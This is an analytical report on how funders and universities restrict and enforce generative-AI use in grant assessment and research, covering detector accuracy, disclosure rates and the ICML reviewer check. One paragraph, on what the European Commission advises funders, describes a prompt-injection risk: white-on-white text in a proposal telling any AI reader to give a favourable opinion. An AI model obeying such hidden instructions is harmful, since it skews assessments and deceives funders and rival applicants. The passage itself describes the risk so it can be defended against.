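NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (23 June 2023) bans peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH presented the notice as a clarification of its existing confidentiality rules, and said at the time that using AI to improve the grammar of a draft critique was also a breach. The ban makes no exception for secure tools, so a reviewer at the University of Michigan cannot use the university's own platform for this work.

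In July 2025 NIH also announced that it would not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if AI had substantially developed all or any section of it. If NIH discovers this after making an award, it can refer the case for a research misconduct investigation and suspend or end the grant. In the same notice, NIH limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025.

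Both rules appear to remain in force. According to thesify (2026), a company that sells writing software, the reviewer ban is still in place, and NIH's policy statement of March 2026 exempts training grants, research education grants and conference grants from the limit of six. In June 2026 NIH published reminders on using AI when applying for grants, managing awards and doing research. The University of Maine tells its staff to read these reminders together with the 2025 rule (*New NIH Guidance on Use of AI*, 2026).

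Under NIH's 2025 rule, whether AI has "substantially developed" an application is a matter of degree. A researcher who thinks of an experiment and has an assistant write the methods section could honestly believe the idea is original, while NIH might conclude that AI had substantially developed a section. NIH can enforce the rule's limit of six applications just by counting them. The limit curbs large numbers of easily produced applications, however people wrote them, but it also restricts productive researchers who never use AI.

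### Correcting a report without revealing the proposal

Several funders let assessors use AI to improve their English, which mainly helps those who write in a second language. It is hard to do this in a consumer account without revealing details of the proposal, because a good report is full of them. For example, an assessor might write, "Testing the coating on 12 patients will not be enough to detect the expected drop in infections." Asking ChatGPT to correct that sentence would reveal the invention, the sample size and the hypothesis.

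The Australian Research Council (ARC) treats both the ideas and the text of an application as confidential. It permits help with readability but calls it a serious breach to put any application material into public tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. An assessor could therefore use ChatGPT to correct a sentence such as "The budget is reasonable", but could correct few of the important sentences this way, because most of them discuss the application's ideas.

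The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) similarly allows reviewers to polish or translate a report with an AI assistant if they disclose no personal information and no part of the proposal, and do not ask the assistant for arguments. They may use AI to expand bullet points into paragraphs only if the tool is secure and adds no new judgement. The ERC would prefer to receive the bullet points, since "the content of the report is more important than its presentation".

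Many assessors at other funders would also have no need for an assistant if they knew that the panel would accept short notes in imperfect English. A funder that expects several pages of polished prose creates much of the temptation to use the assistants it forbids.

The ERC lets reviewers use AI to search the literature on a proposal's topic, as long as they don't enter the proposal's text or bibliography. UKRI allows reviewers to use AI only to refine language. Read literally, UKRI's policy rules out asking an assistant to explain an unfamiliar technique, which the ERC would allow.

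All these funders agree on the main evaluative tasks, and the ERC's answers are the most specific. A reviewer may not use AI to write a first draft to edit later, judge a project's novelty, or check whether the review has missed an important point. The ERC rules out the last use because deciding what matters in a proposal is part of the evaluation. Some reviewers will find this too strict, since they would run the check after forming their own view.

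### When an employer approves a tool that a funder bars

ANR's charter lists Copilot as a public tool and makes no exception for the versions that many universities license. Suppose a chemist at the University of Manchester, which gives staff Copilot Chat, agrees to assess a proposal for ANR. The university's contract keeps most of what staff enter within the university's own environment, but the chemist still may not upload the proposal, or even their own report on it. The university's approval of Copilot does not change this, because ANR provided the proposal on its own terms.

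The chemist also cannot switch to Emmy or DINUM's assistant, which serve only French public employees. ANR gives them as examples, so a foreign equivalent may qualify, but ANR does not explain in the charter how an assessor abroad would establish that. An open-weight model on the chemist's own computer would probably meet the data requirements. Otherwise the chemist has to write the report without AI, which is manageable for a few pages.

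The ERC allows reviewers to upload a proposal to a licensed system at their university if the contract guarantees that the provider will not store the data or use them for training, and that no unauthorised person can see them. Checking the contract is better than relying on a brand name, but many approved tools would fail this test, including ChatGPT Enterprise on its ordinary terms, which involve storing data for at least 90 days. Most researchers have never seen their university's contract and would have to ask the IT department.

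An ERC reviewer gains little even if their university passes the test, because they still may not ask the assistant to summarise the proposal to save time, assess the methods or draft the review. They could perhaps ask it to find where the applicant discusses the budget, but a PDF reader's search function does that almost as well.

UKRI bars assessors from putting any part of an application into generative AI, whoever provides the tool and whatever the contract. This is stricter than the ERC's rule but much easier to follow, because assessors don't need to know how a tool stores data.

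An employer's rules can also be stricter than a funder's. The ERC allows a CNRS physicist on one of its panels to search for background with ChatGPT. But CNRS presented Emmy to its staff as the only authorised assistant, and the ERC's permission does not change that, so the physicist should use Emmy.

### The committee that renounced AI altogether

The strictest case comes from CNRS itself. At its autumn 2026 session, Section 2 of the CoNRS, which assesses researchers and candidates, unanimously adopted a motion committing its members never to use generative AI in their committee work. The pledge covers online and offline tools, including Emmy.

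Confidentiality cannot explain why the pledge is so broad, because a member could run a model offline on their own computer without disclosing anything. ANR and the ERC would let the same person use a secure tool to tidy a report. The committee presents the pledge as protecting peer evaluation. If members keep their word, a candidate whose career depends on the result can be sure that colleagues read the application and wrote the report themselves.

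The pledge is also simple, because members don't have to work out whether a request counts as searching or judging. But a member who writes in a second language loses help that most people would consider harmless. ARC has acknowledged that generative AI is becoming embedded in the tools assessors use, so following the pledge strictly may require members to switch off features in their word processor or search engine.

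One committee's members made this promise about their own conduct in recruitment and promotion, not grants. It does not bind the other sections that assess CNRS researchers.

The committee is much less strict about candidates' use of AI, but it wants them to disclose it. It recommends that candidates write a general paragraph on whether and how they use AI, followed by a short declaration for each selected piece of work. It suggests a simple declaration for uses such as translation, finding sources or drafting a first version of a paper, and more detail if AI produced original proof arguments, interpreted results or helped identify new research questions.

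Unlike ANR's assessors, Section 2's members read these declarations and treat them as context for a fair evaluation. Section 2 promises not to penalise AI use, but it gives more weight to candidates' scientific autonomy now that AI can help construct a research project. A candidate who declares that an AI assistant found the key step in their best proof may reasonably wonder how the committee will reconcile these positions.

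There is a good case for treating grant applications and recruitment differently. A grant panel mainly needs to know whether a project is worth funding, and can often decide that without knowing who polished the text. A recruitment committee is choosing a person for a permanent post, so it matters which ideas were the candidate's own. The drawback is that candidates have more reason not to disclose some of their AI use.

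### Do assessors follow the rules?

No survey seems to have measured how many grant assessors use AI. The closest figures are for journal peer reviewers, and both of the main surveys of them come from publishers.

*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (Frontiers, 2025) reports that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, based on a survey of 1,645 active researchers worldwide in May and June 2025. Adoption was 87% among early-career researchers, 77% in China and 66% in Africa. Many reviewers used AI to draft reports or summarise findings. Frontiers is optimistic and calls for policies that would let reviewers do more with AI, which suits a publisher that depends on a large supply of willing reviewers.

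IOP Publishing (2025), which belongs to Britain's professional society for physicists, found a lower figure, 32%, in its survey of about 345 people in the physical sciences. The margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap with Frontiers. The two surveys covered different disciplines and countries, and neither result can be generalized to all reviewers.

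IOP also asked reviewers what they used AI for. The most common answer was to improve the flow and grammar of a review they had already written, which UKRI, the ERC and ARC all allow in some form. The second most common was to digest or summarise the manuscript, which suggests that reviewers put all or part of it into a chatbot. Every funder in the table would object if an assessor did that with a proposal in a consumer account. Because some uses are allowed, the share of assessors who break a funder's rule is probably smaller than the share who use AI.

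In the IOP survey, 57% of respondents said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report on a manuscript they had co-authored, and 42% would be unhappy if a reviewer used it to augment the report. Some of those who objected may well have been among the 32% who had used AI in their own reviews.

IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) concludes that current policies "are not preventing widespread use". This is true, but even more reviewers might use AI without them. The report also overstates the share who use AI to write or augment reviews as "more than one-third", when the figure is 32% and includes people who only made summaries.

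Part of IOP's case against AI reviews has also dated quickly. Its claim that chatbots cannot reason at a high level and only predict the next word is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026. The funders' rules do not depend on the models being weak. Uploading a proposal breaks a promise to the applicant even if the assessment is excellent, and a funder may still want a named person to answer for the judgement.

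Grant assessors could be more or less likely than journal reviewers to upload the documents they assess to an AI assistant. Many manuscripts are already public as preprints, so a reviewer may see little harm in uploading one, while assessors may be more careful with proposals because they describe work that nobody has done yet. But proposals are often long, and panel members may be tempted to use an assistant if they have to read many of them before a fixed date.

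The best-known case involving grants comes from Australia. In late June 2023, the Twitter account ARC Tracker reported allegations that assessors for the Australian Research Council were using AI. One researcher had found the words "regenerate response", then the label of a ChatGPT button, at the bottom of an assessment. According to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could "compromise integrity"* (2023), the researcher's university complained and the assessment was removed from the process. Several other applicants also believed that AI had partly written the assessments of their applications.

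ARC banned assessors from using generative AI on 7 July 2023. It argued that information entered into such tools "enters the public domain". This is an exaggeration, because OpenAI's staff and contractors may see a chat but the public cannot. ARC would not say whether it had found any other cases. The researcher behind ARC Tracker doubted that a ban would stop the practice and suggested letting applicants flag "zombie reviews", which merely repeat the proposal. This would also catch poor assessments written by people, and applicants are well placed to notice them.

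ARC later consulted researchers on the use of AI in assessment, and in April 2026 it replaced the ban with its present rule, which lets assessors use AI for help with language. It coordinated the change with Australia's medical research funder, the NHMRC. ARC will now ask assessors whether they used AI, and it still removes an assessment if it suspects improper use.

A Polish company has complained about AI in grant assessment to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The company had applied unsuccessfully to the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme for small companies, in the round that closed on 8 November 2023. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, a letter to the agency that runs the programme, sets out the company's concerns about the experts who evaluated its proposal. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman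 opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026) announced an inquiry in February into whether the institutions had sufficient safeguards.

On 30 October, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the European Commission to keep better records of experts' use of AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026). Without such records, a rejected applicant has little hope of proving that an expert used AI three years ago, and the funder cannot easily show that the expert did not.

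ANR's charter has a similar gap. It requires applicants, who may use almost any assistant, to declare how they used it, but requires no equivalent declaration from assessors, who face much tighter limits. ARC asks assessors directly, which seems better even though some will not answer truthfully.

IOP's main recommendation is that publishers build AI tools into their reviewing systems, so that reviewers don't need to upload manuscripts elsewhere. Funders could do the same, which would let them limit the tools to permitted tasks and record how assessors use them. Assessors would also not have to work out whether rules about Copilot apply to Copilot Chat.

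### What the European Commission advises funders

In October 2026, the European Commission expanded its advice on evaluating proposals in response to researchers' needs. This edition also has a chapter for funders. Funders' own rules take precedence over the advice, so an assessor cannot cite it to justify something that ANR or the ERC forbids.

The May edition gave funders five recommendations, which explain the reasoning behind many of the rules above. The European Commission advised funders to support responsible use of AI in research and to follow its development. It also asked them to make it easy for applicants to report substantial use, both in preparing the application and in the proposed research, without fear of being disadvantaged. ANR's decision to keep declarations from assessors fits this advice, but its requirement that applicants declare help with drafting goes further than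 the Commission suggested, since the Commission did not count basic editing as substantial use.

The May edition allowed funders to use AI to improve their internal processes but said that AI "cannot take a role" in assessing the scientific content of projects. For instance, a funder could use an assistant to check that an application is complete, but not to rank the research plans.

British funders have kept a similar freedom for themselves. The Research Funders Policy Group forbids reviewers to enter applications into generative AI when they develop their reviews. Its members may process applications with AI tools whose contracts protect the data, but they do not let these tools make funding decisions. A funder can check its own contract and decide how its staff use the tool, but it can do neither for thousands of reviewers at other institutions. Reviewers whose universities license the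 same software may still find this unfair.

UKRI (2026) announced eight changes to its assessment process from October, as part of a plan to halve grant processing time by 2031. One is a trial of whether AI could do more in assessment. It compares what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made, and no applicant's funding depends on the result. But agreement with past panels would show only that AI can reproduce their decisions, including any bad ones. To learn whether AI can pick better research, UKRI would also have to look at how funded projects turned out, and it will know much less about the projects it rejected.

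Using AI in this way creates a risk that applicants will manipulate the assessment with hidden instructions. A proposal could include, for example, white text on a white background telling any AI system that reads it to give a favourable opinion. A human assessor would not notice the text, but the AI system might follow it. The Commission's May edition advised funders to prohibit such hidden prompts and to protect the systems that process applications. Funders that ban AI from assessment also need this protection, because an assessor who secretly uploads a proposal could unknowingly pass on the opinion the applicant asked for.

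## Can universities and funders enforce these rules?

Universities and funders can enforce only some of these rules. A university controls its own network, computers and budget, but a researcher can use an AI assistant without any of them. Machine-learning conferences have caught far more people than universities or funders have, partly because they control the documents they send to reviewers and can reject a paper without a disciplinary hearing.

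### Networks, work computers and expense claims

A university can block an assistant's web address on the campus network or log which computers connect to it. This works fairly well for chatbots that people open in a browser at their desks, but not for a phone with its own data connection or a laptop at home. A simple block can also be too broad, because ChatGPT Edu and personal ChatGPT accounts use the same address. Because the traffic is encrypted, ordinary logs record that someone connected but not what they pasted in, which could be a published abstract or 40 interviews.

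Agents are harder to spot. According to Canale and Soulis, a network log often cannot show which program opened a connection to an AI provider, and the connection may run through a delivery network that unrelated services share. A model that runs entirely on the laptop produces no outside traffic, but the employer also has less reason to look for it because it sends no data to an outside company.

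Monitoring software on work computers reveals more. A list of installed programs would include the code editor Cursor, but not a short script that a physicist wrote to call Claude. Looking for agent-like behaviour could flag ordinary software installers, which also connect to a remote service and run commands. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector meant to identify the service a program connects to. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary workloads, repeating the test five times. It found every agent in most runs and did not flag any of the non-AI programs designed to behave like agents.

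The detector caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans in a working day would have a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of catching it at least once. The chance is probably lower for someone who runs an agent for ten minutes between two scans, because for some providers the detector relies on a record that Windows keeps for only one to five minutes.

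Such software also works only on computers where it is installed. Of the 375 American educators in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions*, 83% used personal devices for teaching. Two hundred and thirty-one had downloaded institutional documents, such as student records, to their own devices, and 127 of those educators had automatic backups to a personal cloud account. An employer that monitors only its own computers will miss many of the places where its data is stored.

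Universities learn even less from expense controls. A finance office can reject a claim for ChatGPT Plus or notice a subscription on a university card, but free accounts leave no such record, and more than half of the Cottrell scientists used free versions of commercial tools. A researcher whose claim is rejected may just pay for the subscription privately, leaving the university knowing less than before. Expense claims are probably more useful for deciding what to buy, since ten claims for Claude from one department would suggest that the university's approved tool lacks something those researchers need.

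### How often would a text detector be right?

Text detectors estimate whether an AI model wrote or edited a passage, so they can help enforce only rules about which tasks AI may be used for, such as a ban on AI-written assessments. Even a perfect detector could not enforce rules about which AI tools researchers may use. For example, it could not tell whether a passage came from CNRS's Emmy or a personal Le Chat account, because both use the same company's models. It also could not show what data someone entered.

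Developers usually describe a detector by two rates. Its sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. A funder that is about to accuse an assessor needs to know something else, namely how many of the flagged reports really involved AI. That also depends on how common AI use is:

Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × share who used AI) ÷ (sensitivity × share who used AI + false-positive rate × share who did not)

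Suppose a funder checks 10,000 reports with a detector that has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. Both rates are invented.

| | If 30% used AI | If 2% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that involved AI | 3,000 | 200 |
| AI reports flagged | 2,400 | 160 |
| Human reports flagged by mistake | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97% | 62% |

Both columns use the same detector, but when fewer people use AI, there are more honest reports to flag wrongly and fewer AI-assisted ones to catch. A successful ban would therefore make a flag weaker evidence against any one assessor. If AI use fell from 30% to 2%, more than a third of the people the funder accused would be innocent.

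Going by the surveys of journal reviewers, the true figure is probably closer to 30% than to 2%. But even a correct flag may not mean that an assessor broke the rules, since several funders let assessors use AI to improve their English.

### Measured error rates

The best commercial detectors very rarely flag text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested one of them, Pangram, on 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, and it wrongly flagged one. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With a sample that small, the true rate of false positives could still be around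 1%.

Missed AI text is a bigger problem. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite abstracts from the same journal. The share of rewrites that Pangram missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. If these rates held for the 10,000 reports above, with 2% of assessors using AI, Pangram would wrongly flag about two honest assessors. It would catch 187 of the 200 AI users if they all used GPT-5, but only about 40 if they all used Muse-Glimmer. Grant assessments differ from polished abstracts, so the real rates could be worse.

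Retraining a detector helps, but the retrained detector may flag more human writing or still miss many AI rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno also built their own detectors, and found that one trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false flags near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A university that chooses a detector based on last year's accuracy figures may therefore buy one that misses text from the model its staff now use. Pangram has retired the version of its detector used in this test.

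The evidence on light editing conflicts. When Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of abstracts, the detector Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. They then ran the AI-written texts through a "humaniser", software that disguises AI writing, and each detector flagged at most 4%. On these figures, researchers who openly use AI to tidy up their English are much more likely to be flagged than those who use a humaniser to disguise AI-written text.

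Pangram performed differently in a test by the organisers of one track at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It flagged none of their ten passages after an AI model had proofread or lightly copy-edited them (NeurIPS, 2026). The instructions given to the AI model probably explain much of the difference. The NeurIPS organisers allowed only local corrections, while Karr and colleagues asked for some rewriting and for prose that sounded more human. Many researchers would describe both kinds of editing as "polishing".

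A detector's results also depend on its settings. By default, Pangram analyses text in blocks of about 250 to 350 words. When the NeurIPS organisers switched to blocks of about 100 words, the share of papers with scores of at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the study counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as AI use. An institution should decide what counts as a flag before it looks at anyone's results, and tell people what it decided.

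Human suspicion is a poor substitute for a detector. UKRI tells its assessors not to speculate about, or take into account, whether an applicant used AI.

### Why so few authors disclose AI use

Disclosure rules make detection unnecessary if people tell the truth, but hardly any authors have declared their use of AI. The Peking University study mentioned earlier, He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), found that only 76 of 75,172 papers disclosed help from AI writing tools, even though about 70% of the 5,114 leading journals it examined had a policy on AI and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

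The policies also made no visible difference to how much authors used AI. He and Bu estimated the amount of AI-written text in more than five million papers and found that it grew at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy. Since 70% of journals had one, we would expect roughly this share if the policies had no effect on disclosure either, but the comparison is imprecise because journals differ greatly in how many papers they publish.

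The true disclosure rate could be somewhat higher, because He and Bu looked only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, and a few journals collect declarations through a submission form or cover letter. Some policies were also too new to have affected the papers. The method cannot distinguish AI drafting from language polishing, which some authors may not think worth declaring. A Times Higher Education reader who dictates with speech-recognition software because of a disability pointed out that this software and spellcheckers are also forms of AI, and resented the idea of being put in the same category as ChatGPT users.

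Embarrassment makes the problem worse. In a global survey that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI at work. He and Bu suggest that authors fear harsher reviews and damage to their reputation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by two percentage points, while a journal catches and rejects one in 1,000 authors who stay silent. Staying silent then lowers the chance by a tenth of a percentage point, so disclosure lowers it 20 times as much. Each author who stays silent also makes the next declaration look more unusual. Researchers who used an outside tool have another reason not to disclose it, because their employer may learn that they broke a rule.

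Institutions can change these incentives. ANR does so by hiding applicants' declarations from assessors. The NeurIPS organisers did so by treating a missing declaration as suspicious. They rejected 22 papers with scores of 50% or more because their authors had denied using AI or had made no declaration. Authors who declared some use could have a somewhat higher score without being rejected. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* proposes a short statement of which tool the author used, for what task, at what stage, and how they checked the output. A routine statement like this would carry less stigma if everyone had to make one.

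### Audits and complaints

An audit can show how someone worked, if they kept a record. The NeurIPS track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. It rejected 178 submissions outright, 18.4% of the total, and requested evidence for another 123. Authors had to provide a version history that showed the paper before the AI edits, right after them, and as submitted, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no substantive content.

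This is a much better test than a detector score alone, because it concerns who developed the ideas. It also puts the burden of proof on the author, so someone who wrote honestly in a program without version history could struggle to meet it. The organisers said they might accept equivalent evidence.

A university could audit research projects in a similar way, for instance by comparing a project's consent forms with its data-management plan and asking which software the team used to analyse the interviews. But the university has no access to a researcher's consumer account, and the researcher can delete a chat before the audit. An auditor is therefore more likely to find researchers who didn't know the rules than those who are hiding a breach.

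People can complain about a breach only if they notice signs of it. In the Australian case mentioned earlier, the applicant's research office complained after a ChatGPT label was left in the text. Applicants and editors read the text closely and have a reason to object to it. Research participants see no sign that a researcher has put their interview into a private AI account, so complaints are a poor way to find the breaches that matter most to participants.

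### ICML's check on its reviewers

The largest enforcement case so far comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had two policies for reviewers in 2026. Policy A banned large language models, the technology behind AI assistants, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

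The organisers then checked the reviewers under Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers had used a language model in 795 reviews. ICML had required 398 of the 506 to review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. It rejected the 497 papers linked to these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, and deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model in more than half of their reviews. These are the corrected figures of 26 March; the organisers had first attributed the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.

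ICML used a targeted check rather than a general text detector. If a reviewer had given the paper to a model and copied the answer, the review would contain a recognisable trace. A person then verified every flag. The organisers estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 400 of a hypothetical 40,000 honest reviews.

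Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check was easy to get around and had been publicly known for almost the whole review period. They think it may have caught only the most careless cases, so 506 is a minimum. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, so more than 1% of Policy A reviews broke the rule. The reviewers who were caught had all agreed to the rule, and many had chosen it, so ignorance is a weak explanation for what they did, though some may have forgotten which policy applied to them.

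The ICML case shows that an organization can enforce a rule on a task when it controls the documents, gets explicit agreement in advance, and can apply a penalty quickly. ICML had warned reviewers in its *LLM Policy* that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers. Funders also send documents to their assessors and could probably run a similar check. A university could not do the same for transcripts that its researchers collected themselves.

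The check could not show which account a reviewer had used. This hardly mattered for ICML, because its *Intro LLM Policy* counts consumer subscriptions as privacy-compliant if the user has opted out of training. A reviewer under Policy B could therefore use an account that many universities would treat as an outside tool.

The penalty may also have affected people who had nothing to do with the review, since a rejected paper could have several authors, including doctoral researchers. The organisers said that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

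### Do warnings change behaviour?

The Arizona survey, mentioned above for its figures on personal devices, seems to be the only survey in which academics were asked about warnings. The team surveyed 375 American educators in October and November 2024, of whom 124 worked in higher education and the rest taught in schools. The survey covered teaching software in general, from ChatGPT to the quiz program Kahoot!, and did not focus on research data. It accepted only people who had used tools their institution did not provide, so it cannot show how common such use is.

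About a quarter of the higher-education group knew of an institutional policy on such tools. Across schools and universities, roughly 110 people knew of one, and 22 of them, about one in five, knowingly broke it. This suggests that not knowing about a policy was a more common problem than defying one. One of the 22 complained that their institution offered no workable way to use new technology.

According to the paper's abstract, 107 educators "received formal warnings for using shadow IT" and only 33 adjusted their behaviour. In the results section, however, the same 107 reported institutional warnings about the risks of shadow IT. Such a warning could be an email to all staff, which is very different from a reprimand. The results section is the more reliable account, especially as the paper also describes enforcement as rare.

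On that reading, 31% of the people who had received general advice said they acted on it, by stopping using certain apps, switching to safer ones, turning on two-factor authentication or sharing less data. This is quite a good result for something that may have been a mass email, though there was no comparison group and people may exaggerate their good behaviour. The figure doesn't show that two-thirds of staff would ignore a personal warning from their employer.

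The team also surveyed 21 administrators between December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them in higher education. Only three said their institution strictly prohibited shadow IT, and 13 said it decided case by case. Seven had recommended such tools to teachers. One described the policies as "regularly ignored and rarely enforced". Staff can reasonably conclude that the rules are not serious if the people responsible for them recommend exceptions.

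### Who has been punished?

There seems to be no public case of a university or funder punishing a researcher simply for using an outside AI assistant. Such cases may exist, since employers usually keep disciplinary matters private. The public cases that do involve AI concern false content or people who broke a promise about their own writing or reviewing.

University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* describes a case from February 2025, in which a research application contained references that AI had invented. The Danish Board on Research Misconduct called this fabrication but did not find misconduct, because the researchers had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence. They had not written those sections themselves, and they had followed their institution's procedure for reviewing the application.

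In May 2025 the board did find misconduct by Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen. Bonde had submitted a manuscript with ten fictitious passages and references, including a work by a "John Doe", and withdrew it after the journal's editor noticed. The board took into account the number of fictitious items and Bonde's experience as a researcher. Bonde disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case. According to a legal opinion that he requested, background references are not "data" under Danish law, but Thomas Riis, a law professor at Copenhagen, finds that hard to accept.

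China's main funder of basic research, the NSFC, publishes the names of people it punishes. *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter from the Institute of Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the funder's second list of the year. Most of the 31 cases concern fabricated, plagiarised or purchased data, with bans of three to seven years on applying for grants. One researcher had paid a third party to write grant applications and was banned from applying for five years. Another had leaked information about the review of proposals and lobbied potential assessors, and may neither apply nor assess for five years. The NSFC therefore does punish ghostwriting and breaches of confidentiality when other people are involved, but none of the 31 cases mentions AI.

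Conferences have been more willing to act than employers or funders. Besides ICML and NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference ICLR announced that in 2026 it would reject papers that used language models extensively without disclosing it. Conferences can reject a paper without proving anything to an employment tribunal. They also review thousands of papers at once, so a systematic check is worth the effort.

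### Is every breach research misconduct?

Danish law limits research misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and many other countries use the same three categories. In Denmark the researcher must also have acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and the error must matter to the research. Under this definition, polishing a published abstract with a personal ChatGPT account is not misconduct, even if the employer bans ChatGPT. Riis says that using AI is not in itself a problem for research ethics, as long as researchers disclose it where required and check the output.

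The publisher Frontiers similarly argues in *AI in research* (2026) against treating every AI-related issue as misconduct while the limits of acceptable use remain unclear. Frontiers earns money from publishing papers, many of which now involve AI, so it has an interest in a tolerant rule. The argument is still a good one. A finding of misconduct can end a career, so institutions should not make one over a breach of IT policy.

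Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a report that the University Grants Commission's revised guidelines "treat unacknowledged AI use as plagiarism in PhD work". That could make failing to mention AI editing one of the most serious academic offences. UKRI treats entering confidential material into generative AI tools as a breach of both confidentiality and integrity. This rule is easier to defend because the assessor has broken a promise to the applicant.

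People also disagree about how serious invented references are. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, a former editor of the *Stanford Law Review* argues that they do little damage because they are so obviously wrong, and that citing a real source for something it does not say is much worse. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, thinks invented references might amount to misconduct if repeated and intentional. Both positions depend on what the researcher did with the AI output, regardless of which account produced it.

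A breach can do harm even if it falls short of research misconduct. The postdoc in the earlier example, who uploaded 40 interviews about chronic illness, did not fabricate or plagiarise anything, but the upload broke a promise to 40 people and probably data protection law as well. An employer can treat that as a serious data breach, and penalise it accordingly, without calling it research misconduct.

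### How strict should enforcement be?

Staff privacy is a strong objection to close monitoring, and Canale and Soulis designed their detector with it in mind. The detector does not read content or block anything, and it shows users a notice they must acknowledge. This is far better than secret surveillance, but the software still scans the computer every hour with full system privileges. European data protection law also covers staff, so a university there would have to justify the monitoring and tell them about it.

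Academic freedom strengthens the objection to monitoring if an employer wants to read researchers' prompts. These may reveal an unpublished idea, a confidential source or criticism of the university. A historian who interviews political dissidents, for example, has good reason to keep the interview files from the IT department. Logging connections is less intrusive than reading content, but it reveals less about whether any data were at risk.

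Strict enforcement would also affect some researchers more than others. Doctoral researchers and technicians often work on computers that the university manages, while a professor may own a private laptop. Detectors add to the inequality, since earlier studies cited by Nakajima and Mizuno found that they flagged writing by non-native English speakers more often. Karr and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts but 26.6% of those in theology. That gap may not reflect bias, because Pangram flagged no abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in either field, so theologians may use AI more. But a university that can't tell whether the detector is biased or theologians use AI more should not discipline a theologian because of a score.

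Critics also warn that enforcement drives AI use out of sight. Researchers can switch to a phone when a website is blocked, and use a humaniser to disguise AI-written text. Canale and Soulis cite a model of workplace AI in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as doing nothing. The model relies on assumptions rather than measurements of staff behaviour, but its result is consistent with the fact that most of the controls above work only on the university's own equipment.

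One argument for enforcement is that unenforced rules do not protect research participants. A person who describes an illness to an interviewer cannot check where the transcript goes, and depends entirely on the university to keep its promise. Grant applicants are in the same position when an assessor reads their unpublished ideas. If universities and funders never check, people who ignore the rules save time that honest people spend following them.

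This reply is convincing for confidential data but weak for harmless text. A researcher who asks ChatGPT to shorten a published abstract puts no one at risk, so a university gains little by looking for such cases. It would do better to focus on projects with health data, interviews or a partner's secrets. It already reviews ethics applications and data-management plans for these projects, and can ask then which tools the team will use.

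Harsh penalties can also make it harder to protect participants. A university will usually learn that data went into a private account only if the researcher reports it, and a postdoc who expects to lose their job for uploading interviews has a strong reason to delete the chat and say nothing. Universities could promise lighter penalties to people who report a mistake promptly and reserve severe ones for people who conceal it.
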